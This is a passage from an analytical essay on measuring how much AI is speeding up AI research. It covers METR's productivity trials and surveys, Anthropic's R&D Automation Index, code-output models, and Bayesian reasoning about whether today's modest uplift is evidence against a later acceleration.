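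This is a small shift in one research area, and the evidence is a few people's recollections of their own work. It is also hard to divide credit for an idea that comes out of a conversation. But the shift is some evidence against a fixed division of labor in which people supply the ideas and AI carries them out. In pre-training, AI has begun to contribute ideas while still failing at most of the serving code that researchers ask it to write. The last tasks to need people may therefore be an assortment of awkward jobs, rather than just the ones that require the most insight.

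OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained to the company about "AI slop", low-quality output that they have to review closely before using at scale. One pre-training researcher agreed that people choose ideas better today but had no confidence that this would last. In a survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months, so agents can be very valuable long before they can work alone.

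### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers all of its AI research and development, not only the tasks that researchers hand to agents. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI collaborates with people, and at level 4, it leads the task from start to finish under supervision. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so at least 64% was at level 3.

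By Newman's test, these figures are evidence against a tail of tasks that AI barely helps with, since less than a tenth of Anthropic's research is below level 3. They are less useful for judging how much supervision the work still needs. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Infobae reports that none of the measured work ran fully autonomously. The index could therefore reach 100% while people still checked every result.

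The sharp rise may also exaggerate the change in human work. Suppose Claude's share of each of a hundred similar tasks grows from 75% to 85%, and a task counts as led by Claude once its share passes 80%. The index for those tasks jumps from 0 to 100%, while the human share falls from 25% to 15% and the maximum speedup rises from 4 to about 6.7 times. A logistic curve through Anthropic's two figures would pass 90% by early 2027, but if many tasks happened to cross the threshold together, the next group could take much longer to cross it.

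Anthropic also has its own models rate the work, as it acknowledges in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A model might overrate a contribution because it is long and fluent, or miss decisions made in meetings and never written down. If Anthropic kept using the same model and instructions, a constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its trend. The unrecorded decisions are harder to correct for, because they are most common in planning and judgement, the work that would make up a slow tail. Human researchers could rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's scores, and record how much of their own time each task still took.

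## How much has AI sped up AI researchers so far?

Success rates and Anthropic's index describe the work AI does. The research speedup $S$ depends on how much the same people would have got done without AI, which nobody observes. METR has tried to measure this by taking AI away from programmers on randomly chosen tasks. Surveys rely on people's guesses, and Thomas Kwa has tried to infer the speedup from the amount of code Anthropic produces.

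### Trials that take the AI away

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They described each task and forecast how long it would take, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing more lines of code with AI could not make them look faster.

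Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. That belief implies a speedup factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, so they overestimated AI's effect by a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts from outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, at cuts of 39% and 38%.

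Screen recordings helped explain the result: with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warn that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. Much research code is new, and AI has improved greatly since the study, so the 19% is a poor guide to today's speedup. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still relevant because most of the later evidence is self-reported.

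In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more, respectively. These are speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, and neither is clearly different from 1.

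METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI stayed out of the trial. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150, so the lower pay probably deterred some people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

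Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. All ten then take 15 hours instead of 20, a speedup of 1.33. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with to a trial, the trial will show no speedup.

Some participants also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20% using values chosen to lean high, compared with 6% across METR's whole sample. But no reanalysis can include tasks that nobody submitted. As the speedup grows, fewer people will agree to work without AI, so trials of this design will become less reliable.

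### What researchers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer people's tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was a factor of 3. For value, it asked three questions, including how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

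Value is closer to the research speedup $S$, because a laboratory advances by doing useful work, not by completing more tasks. On one of the value questions, the median respondent also gave a retrospective estimate of 1.3 for March 2025. This is close to the speedup of 1.25 that programmers in METR's first trial thought they were getting at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people, so their estimate may still be right for them, but its agreement with the programmers' estimate is no evidence that it is.

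METR lists several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

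In one survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Anthropic later surveyed 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and published the answers in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Their estimated productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. These correspond to speedups of 1.3 to 8, with a mean of 2.5 and a median of 2. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, and the estimates were lower than in previous surveys of "superusers".

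The same 16 people also judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to rule this out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this use of the survey. Anthropic told staff in the questionnaire that their answers would help rule the capability in or out, and included a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. It also followed up with five people whose answers suggested a more capable model. METR thought these choices could make the model look weaker than it was, so some biases in Anthropic's surveys may understate what AI can do. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, which applies to the productivity estimates too.

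The estimates rose again with Claude Mythos Preview. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic says the poll asked about projects that people would have been working on regardless, and it expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In a separate Anthropic survey, only one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. The two results are compatible, because a tool can make someone much faster without being able to do the whole job, and they suggest that people were still doing much of the work.

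### Why self-reports run high

When people estimate how much AI speeds them up, they tend to think of the tasks on which it helped most. Suppose a researcher who spent half the week coding now codes four times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of $1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6$, but the researcher may answer "four times".

They may also count work that they would not have done without AI. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would take 3.9 weeks (0.9 for the ordinary work and three for the website), so the academic can truthfully report a 3.9-fold speedup. But the ordinary work went no faster, and the academic would not have spent three weeks building the website by hand.

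Anthropic asked about projects that people would have done anyway. That wording should exclude the website, but it doesn't exclude extra tasks within a project, such as a dashboard that makes the results slightly easier to read. Anthropic warns that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such details.

Selection bias adds to the error. People who are enthusiastic about AI, or who have thought a lot about it, are more likely to finish a long survey about it, so METR's surveys probably miss people who gain little from AI. Enthusiasm for AI also kept programmers out of METR's second trial, so the trial missed people who gain a lot. The true speedup for these groups therefore probably lies between the two sets of results.

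The factor of 1.5 from the first trial may not apply to the surveys, because it comes from 16 programmers who were mostly new to their tools, and nobody has measured it for AI researchers in 2026. Correcting for it would reduce Anthropic's fourfold speedup to about 2.7 and a reported speedup of 2 to about 1.3. Some errors may also make the surveys understate the speedup. People may overlook valuable work that only became possible with AI, and a survey of individuals misses what agents achieve on their own and any gains from reorganising the company.

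### From eight times the code to a research speedup

Code output doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The number of lines Anthropic merged per contributor was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa's July 2026 analysis for METR, it then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. (Anthropic's own article gives the starting period as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another.)

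Kwa converts this increase into a research speedup with a Cobb-Douglas function. Let $b$ be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and let $q_n$ and $q_o$ be the amounts of coding and other work they complete. Research output is

$$Y = q_n^{\,b}\,q_o^{\,1-b}$$

If code output rises by a factor $M$ and AI gives no help with anything else, $q_o$ stays the same and research output rises by

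$$S = M^{b}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $M = 8$, $S$ is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Cobb-Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between coding and other work, which might be wrong. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a CES function. If $g$ is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding, and researchers divide their time optimally, then

$$S = \left[b\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-b)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{S^{\sigma-1}}$$

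For each elasticity, the eightfold increase determines both $g$ and $S$.

| Elasticity, $\sigma$ | Code per hour, $g$ | Share of time still spent coding | Research speedup, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated speedup hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers shift time to other work as coding gets faster. They then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If coding is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, so a much smaller gain in coding speed explains the same increase. The cancellation is partly luck, since it works best when code output rises by a factor of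 $e^2$ (about 7.4), which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of eight.

The result is more sensitive to the original share of time spent on code. Kwa sets this share at half but says he is quite uncertain about it. With his Cobb-Douglas formula, a 30% share gives a speedup of 1.9x and a 60% share gives 3.5x.

Kwa also uses the table to estimate the elasticity. At $\sigma = 0.3$, researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible, so he concludes that $\sigma$ is at least 0.5. If he is right, the strict form of Amdahl's law doesn't describe how coding and other research combine at Anthropic. But his conclusion depends on the new code being as useful per line as the old. Under the strict law, useful code output could at most double in this case, so the law could still hold if the line count overstates the increase in useful code by a factor of at least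 four.

Kwa considers several ways the count might exaggerate the speedup. One is that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for one quick check, much more than code on which an expensive training run depends. He models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, AI must now make low-stakes coding 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster to explain the eightfold increase. The research speedup is then 2.5. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 as the share of coding time originally spent on low-stakes code varies from 90% to 30%.

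AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the speedup to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that the factor is larger than two. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, so a switch from human code to longer AI code can't explain most of the later rise to eight times.

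The code might also be barely useful, or people might write it because coding with AI is fun. Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate is a speedup of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI help with other work would raise the speedup. For example, if AI made the non-coding half of research 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa begins his note by saying that others at METR disagree with him. His colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold speedup plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value, so the real increase would be closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a speedup of only 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who has merged code in the past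 12 months, so the average could change because people started or stopped coding.

Whether the speedup is closer to 1.6 or 2.5 depends mostly on how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could narrow the range by having engineers review a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026. For each change, they would estimate how long it would have taken by hand and whether anyone would have bothered to make it. Outsiders can't do this without access to the code.

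### From faster researchers to faster progress

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt separates several things that Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure could mean. One is that last week's work, which would include the academic's website, would have taken four times as long without AI. Another is that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster every employee would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally well off without AI. He calls this "serial labor acceleration", and it is the closest of the three to $S$.

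He then estimates what a true fourfold speedup of this kind would do to AI progress:

1. By his rule of thumb, which raises the labour speedup to the power 0.55, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast if computing power stays the same.
2. Only about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.75 times as fast.

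By the same method, doubling the pace of AI progress requires a speedup of about 5.3 times. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold speedup would multiply the pace of progress by 1.3 with an exponent of 0.3, and by 2.1 with an exponent of 0.7.

He did not believe the speedup was 4. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was 1.55 for the company as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. By his formula, a speedup of 1.55 makes AI progress about 18% faster.

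Anthropic also puts the progress multiplier from Mythos Preview below 2, but it thinks reaching 2 would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or a speedup of about 40. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, and by his formula a true speedup of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. The disagreement is about the labour exponent. If a 40-fold speedup only doubles progress, the exponent is about 0.19, which is far below Greenblatt's 0.55 but near the middle of the range in Kwa's forecasting model, 0.1 to 0.35. Anthropic's estimate is therefore less unusual than it looks next to Greenblatt's, although the company has not published its calculation. With an exponent of 0.19, even a true fourfold speedup would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

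Anthropic has also looked directly for faster progress by combining many benchmarks into a single capability score. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, this score rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic nevertheless attributes the gains it could identify to human research, because the people responsible said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but were smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

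The company withholds the details of these advances, so outsiders have to take the interviews largely on trust. Interviews could also miss AI's indirect contributions. If a researcher has a good idea a month earlier because AI fixed their bugs, they may correctly describe the idea as human, and the interview would miss the month AI saved. On the other hand, a short burst of progress can have many causes, and the score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest models.

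In the Mythos Preview system card, as quoted by Kwa, Anthropic judged that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In September 2026, it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1, describing the model's ability to speed up internal AI research as "in line with current trends". External testing by METR was consistent with this assessment. But the speedup can keep growing while a model is in line with the trend, so the September statement doesn't give a value for $S$.

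### Working back to the automated share

If AI takes no time over its tasks, Amdahl's formula $S = 1/(1-f)$ can be turned round to give the automated share:

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{S}$$

A speedup of 1.5 to 2 fits much of the evidence from the first half of 2026, including METR's value questions, Greenblatt's guess and Rush's discounted version of the code figures. A speedup of 1.5 means $f$ is about 0.33, and a speedup of 2 means it is 0.5. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 would put $f$ at 0.6. By Greenblatt's conversion, a speedup of 1.5 makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, and a speedup of 2 makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

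Like the strict law, the inversion assumes that people move freely to the remaining work and that research needs every task in fixed proportions. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Research speedup, $S$ | $f$ under the strict law | AI works only three times as fast as people | Only half of the freed people are useful elsewhere | Tasks can partly replace one another, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
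|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

A twofold speedup is therefore compatible with an automated share from 0.29 to 0.75. If AI is slow or redeployment is poor, AI must be doing more of the work to produce the observed speedup. If a laboratory can substitute one task for another, a smaller automated share is enough. Kwa's argument that $\sigma$ is at least 0.5 between coding and other research would favour the lower shares, if the new code is as useful as he assumes.

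Even an exact value of $f$ would not show which work AI has taken over. At $f = 0.33$, AI might do a third of the tasks without any help, or it might save a third of the time on every task, with people still involved in all of them. Both make research 1.5 times faster. Distinguishing the two cases requires time records for separate tasks.

METR's autumn estimate implies that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which suggests a higher automated share. By Greenblatt's conversion, that requires a research speedup of about 3.7, or an automated share of 0.73 under the strict form of Amdahl's law. This speedup is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, but AI improved between the two dates, so the staff may have been wrong in March even if METR was right in the autumn. At the lower end of METR's range, if AI still caused 80% of the acceleration,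 the required speedup is only about 1.7.

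## Is modest uplift today evidence against a later acceleration?

Most estimates for the first half of 2026 put the research speedup $S$ between 1.5 and 2. Amdahl's law gives these speedups whenever AI does a third to a half of the work, whatever later happens to the rest, so they fit both a large later acceleration and the sceptic's view that AI will never make research dramatically faster. The three paths compared earlier all start from $S = 2$, but on one the speedup levels off near 20, and on another it diverges within five years.

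### Modest uplift as a likelihood ratio

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(N\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid N)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(N)}$$

Let $A$ be the hypothesis that $S$ passes 10 by the end of 2030, $N$ the hypothesis that it does not, and $E$ the observation that $S$ was 2 or less in early 2026. The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability for $A$ and thinks $E$ had a 70% chance if $A$ is true and a 90% chance if $N$ is. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which lowers her probability for $A$ from 30% to 25%.

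A ratio of 1 would have left her forecast unchanged, so modest uplift is weak evidence here. It would be strong evidence only if she thought that a speedup of 10 by 2030 almost always requires a speedup above 2 by early 2026. The earlier paths give no reason to think so. From $S = 2$, the speedup reaches 10 after four years if automation rises by ten percentage points a year, and after about two years and four months if the unautomated share halves every year.

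### If high uplift would count, its absence counts too

In Redwood Research's post on the fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt writes that a true fourfold speedup would shorten his median timeline for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3, and for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to 2.5.

Anyone who would shorten their timelines that much after seeing a high uplift measurement has to lengthen them at least a little after seeing a low one. Otherwise, they could predict before seeing the result that it would shorten their timelines on average, so they should have shortened them already.

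The forecaster gave a speedup above 2 a 30% chance under $A$ and a 10% chance under $N$, a likelihood ratio of 3. Observing such a speedup would therefore have raised her probability of $A$ from 30% to 56%, but she thought there was only a 16% chance of observing one. A lower speedup, which had an 84% chance, would have reduced her probability by five points to 25%, so the two possible changes balance when weighted by their chances.

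The more surprising a high reading would be, the less its absence means. If a true fourfold speedup had a 10% chance under $A$ and 1% under $N$, seeing it would raise her probability to 81%, and not seeing it would lower it only to 28%. Greenblatt thought a fourfold speedup very unlikely. If he gave it a 5% chance, ruling it out should have pushed his median for the Automated Coder back by less than two months. (This is rough, because medians don't average the way probabilities do.)

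Nearly all of his update would come from concluding that AI is further along than he had realised, and little from expecting faster progress from the same starting point. He uses uplift mainly to estimate where AI is now on the curve. His own guess of 1.55 corresponds to an automated share of about 0.35 under the strict law. This helps estimate how much work AI still has to take over, but is of little use for predicting how long that will take.

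### Soon, ever, and how large

Modest uplift is much stronger evidence against an acceleration next year than against one in the 2030s. The next table splits the forecaster's two hypotheses into four periods, using hypothetical probabilities consistent with her earlier ones.

| When $S$ first passes 10 | Prior probability | Chance of $S$ above 2 in early 2026 | Probability if $S$ was 2 or less | Probability if $S$ was above 2 |
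|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 5% | 80% | 1% | 25% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 25% | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| After 2030 | 50% | 10% | 54% | 31% |
| Never | 20% | 10% | 21% | 13% |

A low reading cuts the probability of an acceleration by the end of 2027 to about a quarter of what it was. The probability for 2028 to 2030 falls by one percentage point, and the probability that an acceleration never happens rises by one.

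Modest uplift is weaker evidence even against an early acceleration if the measurement is old. If $S - 1$ doubles every five months, the rate at which Daniel Kokotajlo thinks coding uplift is growing, a speedup of 2 measured six months ago would be 3.3 today. Outsiders usually see old measurements. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much acceleration was already under way.

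Proof that AI can't replace researchers also doesn't rule out that research is accelerating. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's case for low risk partly because it overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Under the strict law, a laboratory with $f = 0.8$ still needs people for a fifth of the work, but its research runs five times as fast.

We can infer almost nothing about the eventual size of an acceleration from today's $S$ alone, because the AI speed factor hardly affects $S$ when AI does half the work but determines it at full automation.

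Measuring the progress multiplier along with $S$ would help more. If a doubling of research labour makes progress 1.46 times faster, the labour exponent is 0.55. If it makes progress 1.15 times faster, the exponent is 0.2. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour rises 900-fold at full automation. Software progress would then be 42 times faster with the first exponent and 4 times faster with the second. A difference of about a quarter in today's multiplier becomes a tenfold difference at full automation, and no existing estimate is precise enough to detect the difference today.

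### A reading that was less modest

By November 2026 it was no longer clear that uplift was modest. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. AI's estimated contribution was a factor of about 1.7, which implies a research speedup of about 3.7 by Greenblatt's conversion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that many people shortened their timelines. That was reasonable, but it implies that the earlier, lower readings were slight evidence for longer timelines.

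How far to update depends on how reliable the new estimate is. Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster.

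Staff estimates of their own productivity gains have also risen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These estimates come from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

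Measurement error brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose one reading in five puts the speedup on the wrong side of 2. A report of a high speedup then has a 38% chance under $A$ and a 26% chance under $N$. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, and the forecaster's probability of $A$ rises from 30% to 39% instead of 56%. A speedup above 2 was also less surprising in October than it would have been in early 2026, so she should probably update even less.

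### Observations that would be more informative

The fraction of the remaining human work that AI takes over each year is a better guide to what comes next. The table below gives that fraction for the three earlier paths.

| Year | Ten points a year | Remaining share halves | Levels off at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 26% |
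| 5 | 100% | 50% | 18% |

By year three, the fraction is rising on the path that later diverges and falling on the path that levels off, even though the second path still has the higher speedup. The trend could change afterwards, for instance if the last few tasks are much harder.

This test needs better data than surveys provide. If the true speedup is 2 and an estimate can be off by 20% either way, the remaining share calculated from it could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.63. With that much error, a change from 20% to 25% a year would be too small to detect. Records of how long people spend on each kind of task would be better, if they also show how long the same work took before AI.

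Time records would also show whether $S$ rises as $f$ does. Suppose the recorded automated share is 0.8, but research runs only 1.5 times faster instead of five. One explanation is that only an eighth of the freed people are useful on the remaining work, in which case the speedup would still reach about 13 at $f = 0.99$. Another is that AI does its tasks only 1.7 times as fast as people, so the speedup could never exceed 1.7 until AI itself got faster. A laboratory could tell the two apart by checking whether research is held up by people's tasks or by AI's.

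Researchers can also track whether the list of tasks that only people can do gets shorter. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They warn that data on the upper rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation. In the meantime, they suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next.

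In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, but there is now a little evidence on research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Making good individual decisions doesn't show that a model can lead a research programme for months, but the result is evidence against the view that models would make no progress on judgement.

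The list also has to include new tasks. If people take on a new kind of work for every kind that AI takes over, the list never gets shorter, and the "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues describe is the better model. They also propose recording how often people review AI's work and what fraction of improvements AI would deserve first authorship for.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting by companies on the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or the number of model improvements that began as AI's ideas.

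### How the argument could become unfalsifiable

Each year without an acceleration rules out the scenarios in which it would have come by then. In the forecaster's table, a speedup that has not passed 10 by the end of 2030 eliminates the first two rows, and the probability of "never" rises from 20% in the prior column to 29%. If $S$ is 2.5 in 2030 and 3 in 2035, someone could still defend the claim that research will accelerate eventually by saying that the curve always looks like this before the steep part. They could say the same at any later date if the steep part still hadn't come.

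Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by saying after each advance that the tasks AI has just learned were the easy ones.

Forecasters can address this by stating in advance what they expect to see and by when. Kokotajlo's August estimate is specific enough to test, since it implies that coding uplift will rise from 2 to about 6.3 by August 2027. If careful measurements then show an uplift of only 3, uplift minus one will have taken a year to double instead of five months. At that pace, coding uplift would reach 20, his threshold for an Automated Coder, in late 2030 rather than May 2028.

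Forecasters who prefer probabilities can set a checkpoint. Suppose the forecaster gives $S > 4$ by the end of 2028 an 80% chance under $A$ and a 15% chance under $N$. If $S$ passes 4 by then, her probability for $A$ rises from 30% to 70%. If it doesn't, it falls to 9%.

Someone who expects a very abrupt onset can't honestly give 80%, because on the path of ten points a year the speedup is still only 3.3 after two years. They can give a lower number, but then their view gains less support if $S$ does pass 4. If they think modest uplift is equally likely with or without a later acceleration, they can't cite it as a sign that the acceleration is coming.

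### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The Georgetown workshop included people who expected rapid progress towards full automation and people who expected a plateau. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups assume different models of how research works, and each group can use its model to explain away contrary evidence.

One example is that AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect rapid improvement once it is fixed. An opposite example is a growing share of automated tasks. The person who expects fast progress thinks each newly automated task will help automate the next, while the person who expects slow progress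 suspects that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle faster.

Someone who expects fast progress and a sceptic may disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. Suppose the automated share of research rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The person who expects fast progress starts at 60% and thinks this rise is four times as likely if a large acceleration is coming. The sceptic starts at 10% and thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely. They end up at 86% and 11%, so the same data widen the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 75.

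Access to a company's internal data does not remove the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Some of the assumptions can be tested, though. If the sceptic is right that AI is automating only the tasks that are easy to check, its success rate on hard-to-check tasks should fall further behind its rate on easy-to-check ones. If both rates rise at the same pace for several years, the sceptic's likelihood ratio of 1.1 becomes hard to defend. The two sides could agree on this test before they see the results.

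### Is there a milestone to wait for?

Arvind Narayanan doubts that any single laboratory achievement will change everything at once. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he divides a technology's effect into four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He expects the last stage to take decades, and says it has not really started even in software engineering. He gives the example of factory owners, who gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

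By the same logic, another possible reason for modest uplift inside AI companies is that they haven't yet reorganised around their agents. If so, $S$ could rise for years without any new AI capability. But an AI company with a few thousand employees can probably reorganise much faster than a country's factories did.

Narayanan also thinks the outside world limits the speed of AI development. As Ajeya Cotra summarises his reasoning in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to test them in real conditions, wait for data and find people willing to put up with the failures. This is a good reason to expect faster AI research to affect other industries only after a delay. It is a weaker argument against an acceleration of the research itself, and Narayanan explicitly makes an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement,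 in which AI builds its own successors.

Progress can also be very fast without a single milestone. On the path where the share of research left to automate halves every year, for example, no year stands out from the one before. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the author also expects no single recognisable event, but thinks that AI companies will automate large parts of their research within a year or two, mostly out of public view.

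Even people with inside access may not agree on whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment of the company's progress up to October. She said, as quoted by thezvi, that it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

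## When does the feedback loop sustain itself, and does it start abruptly?

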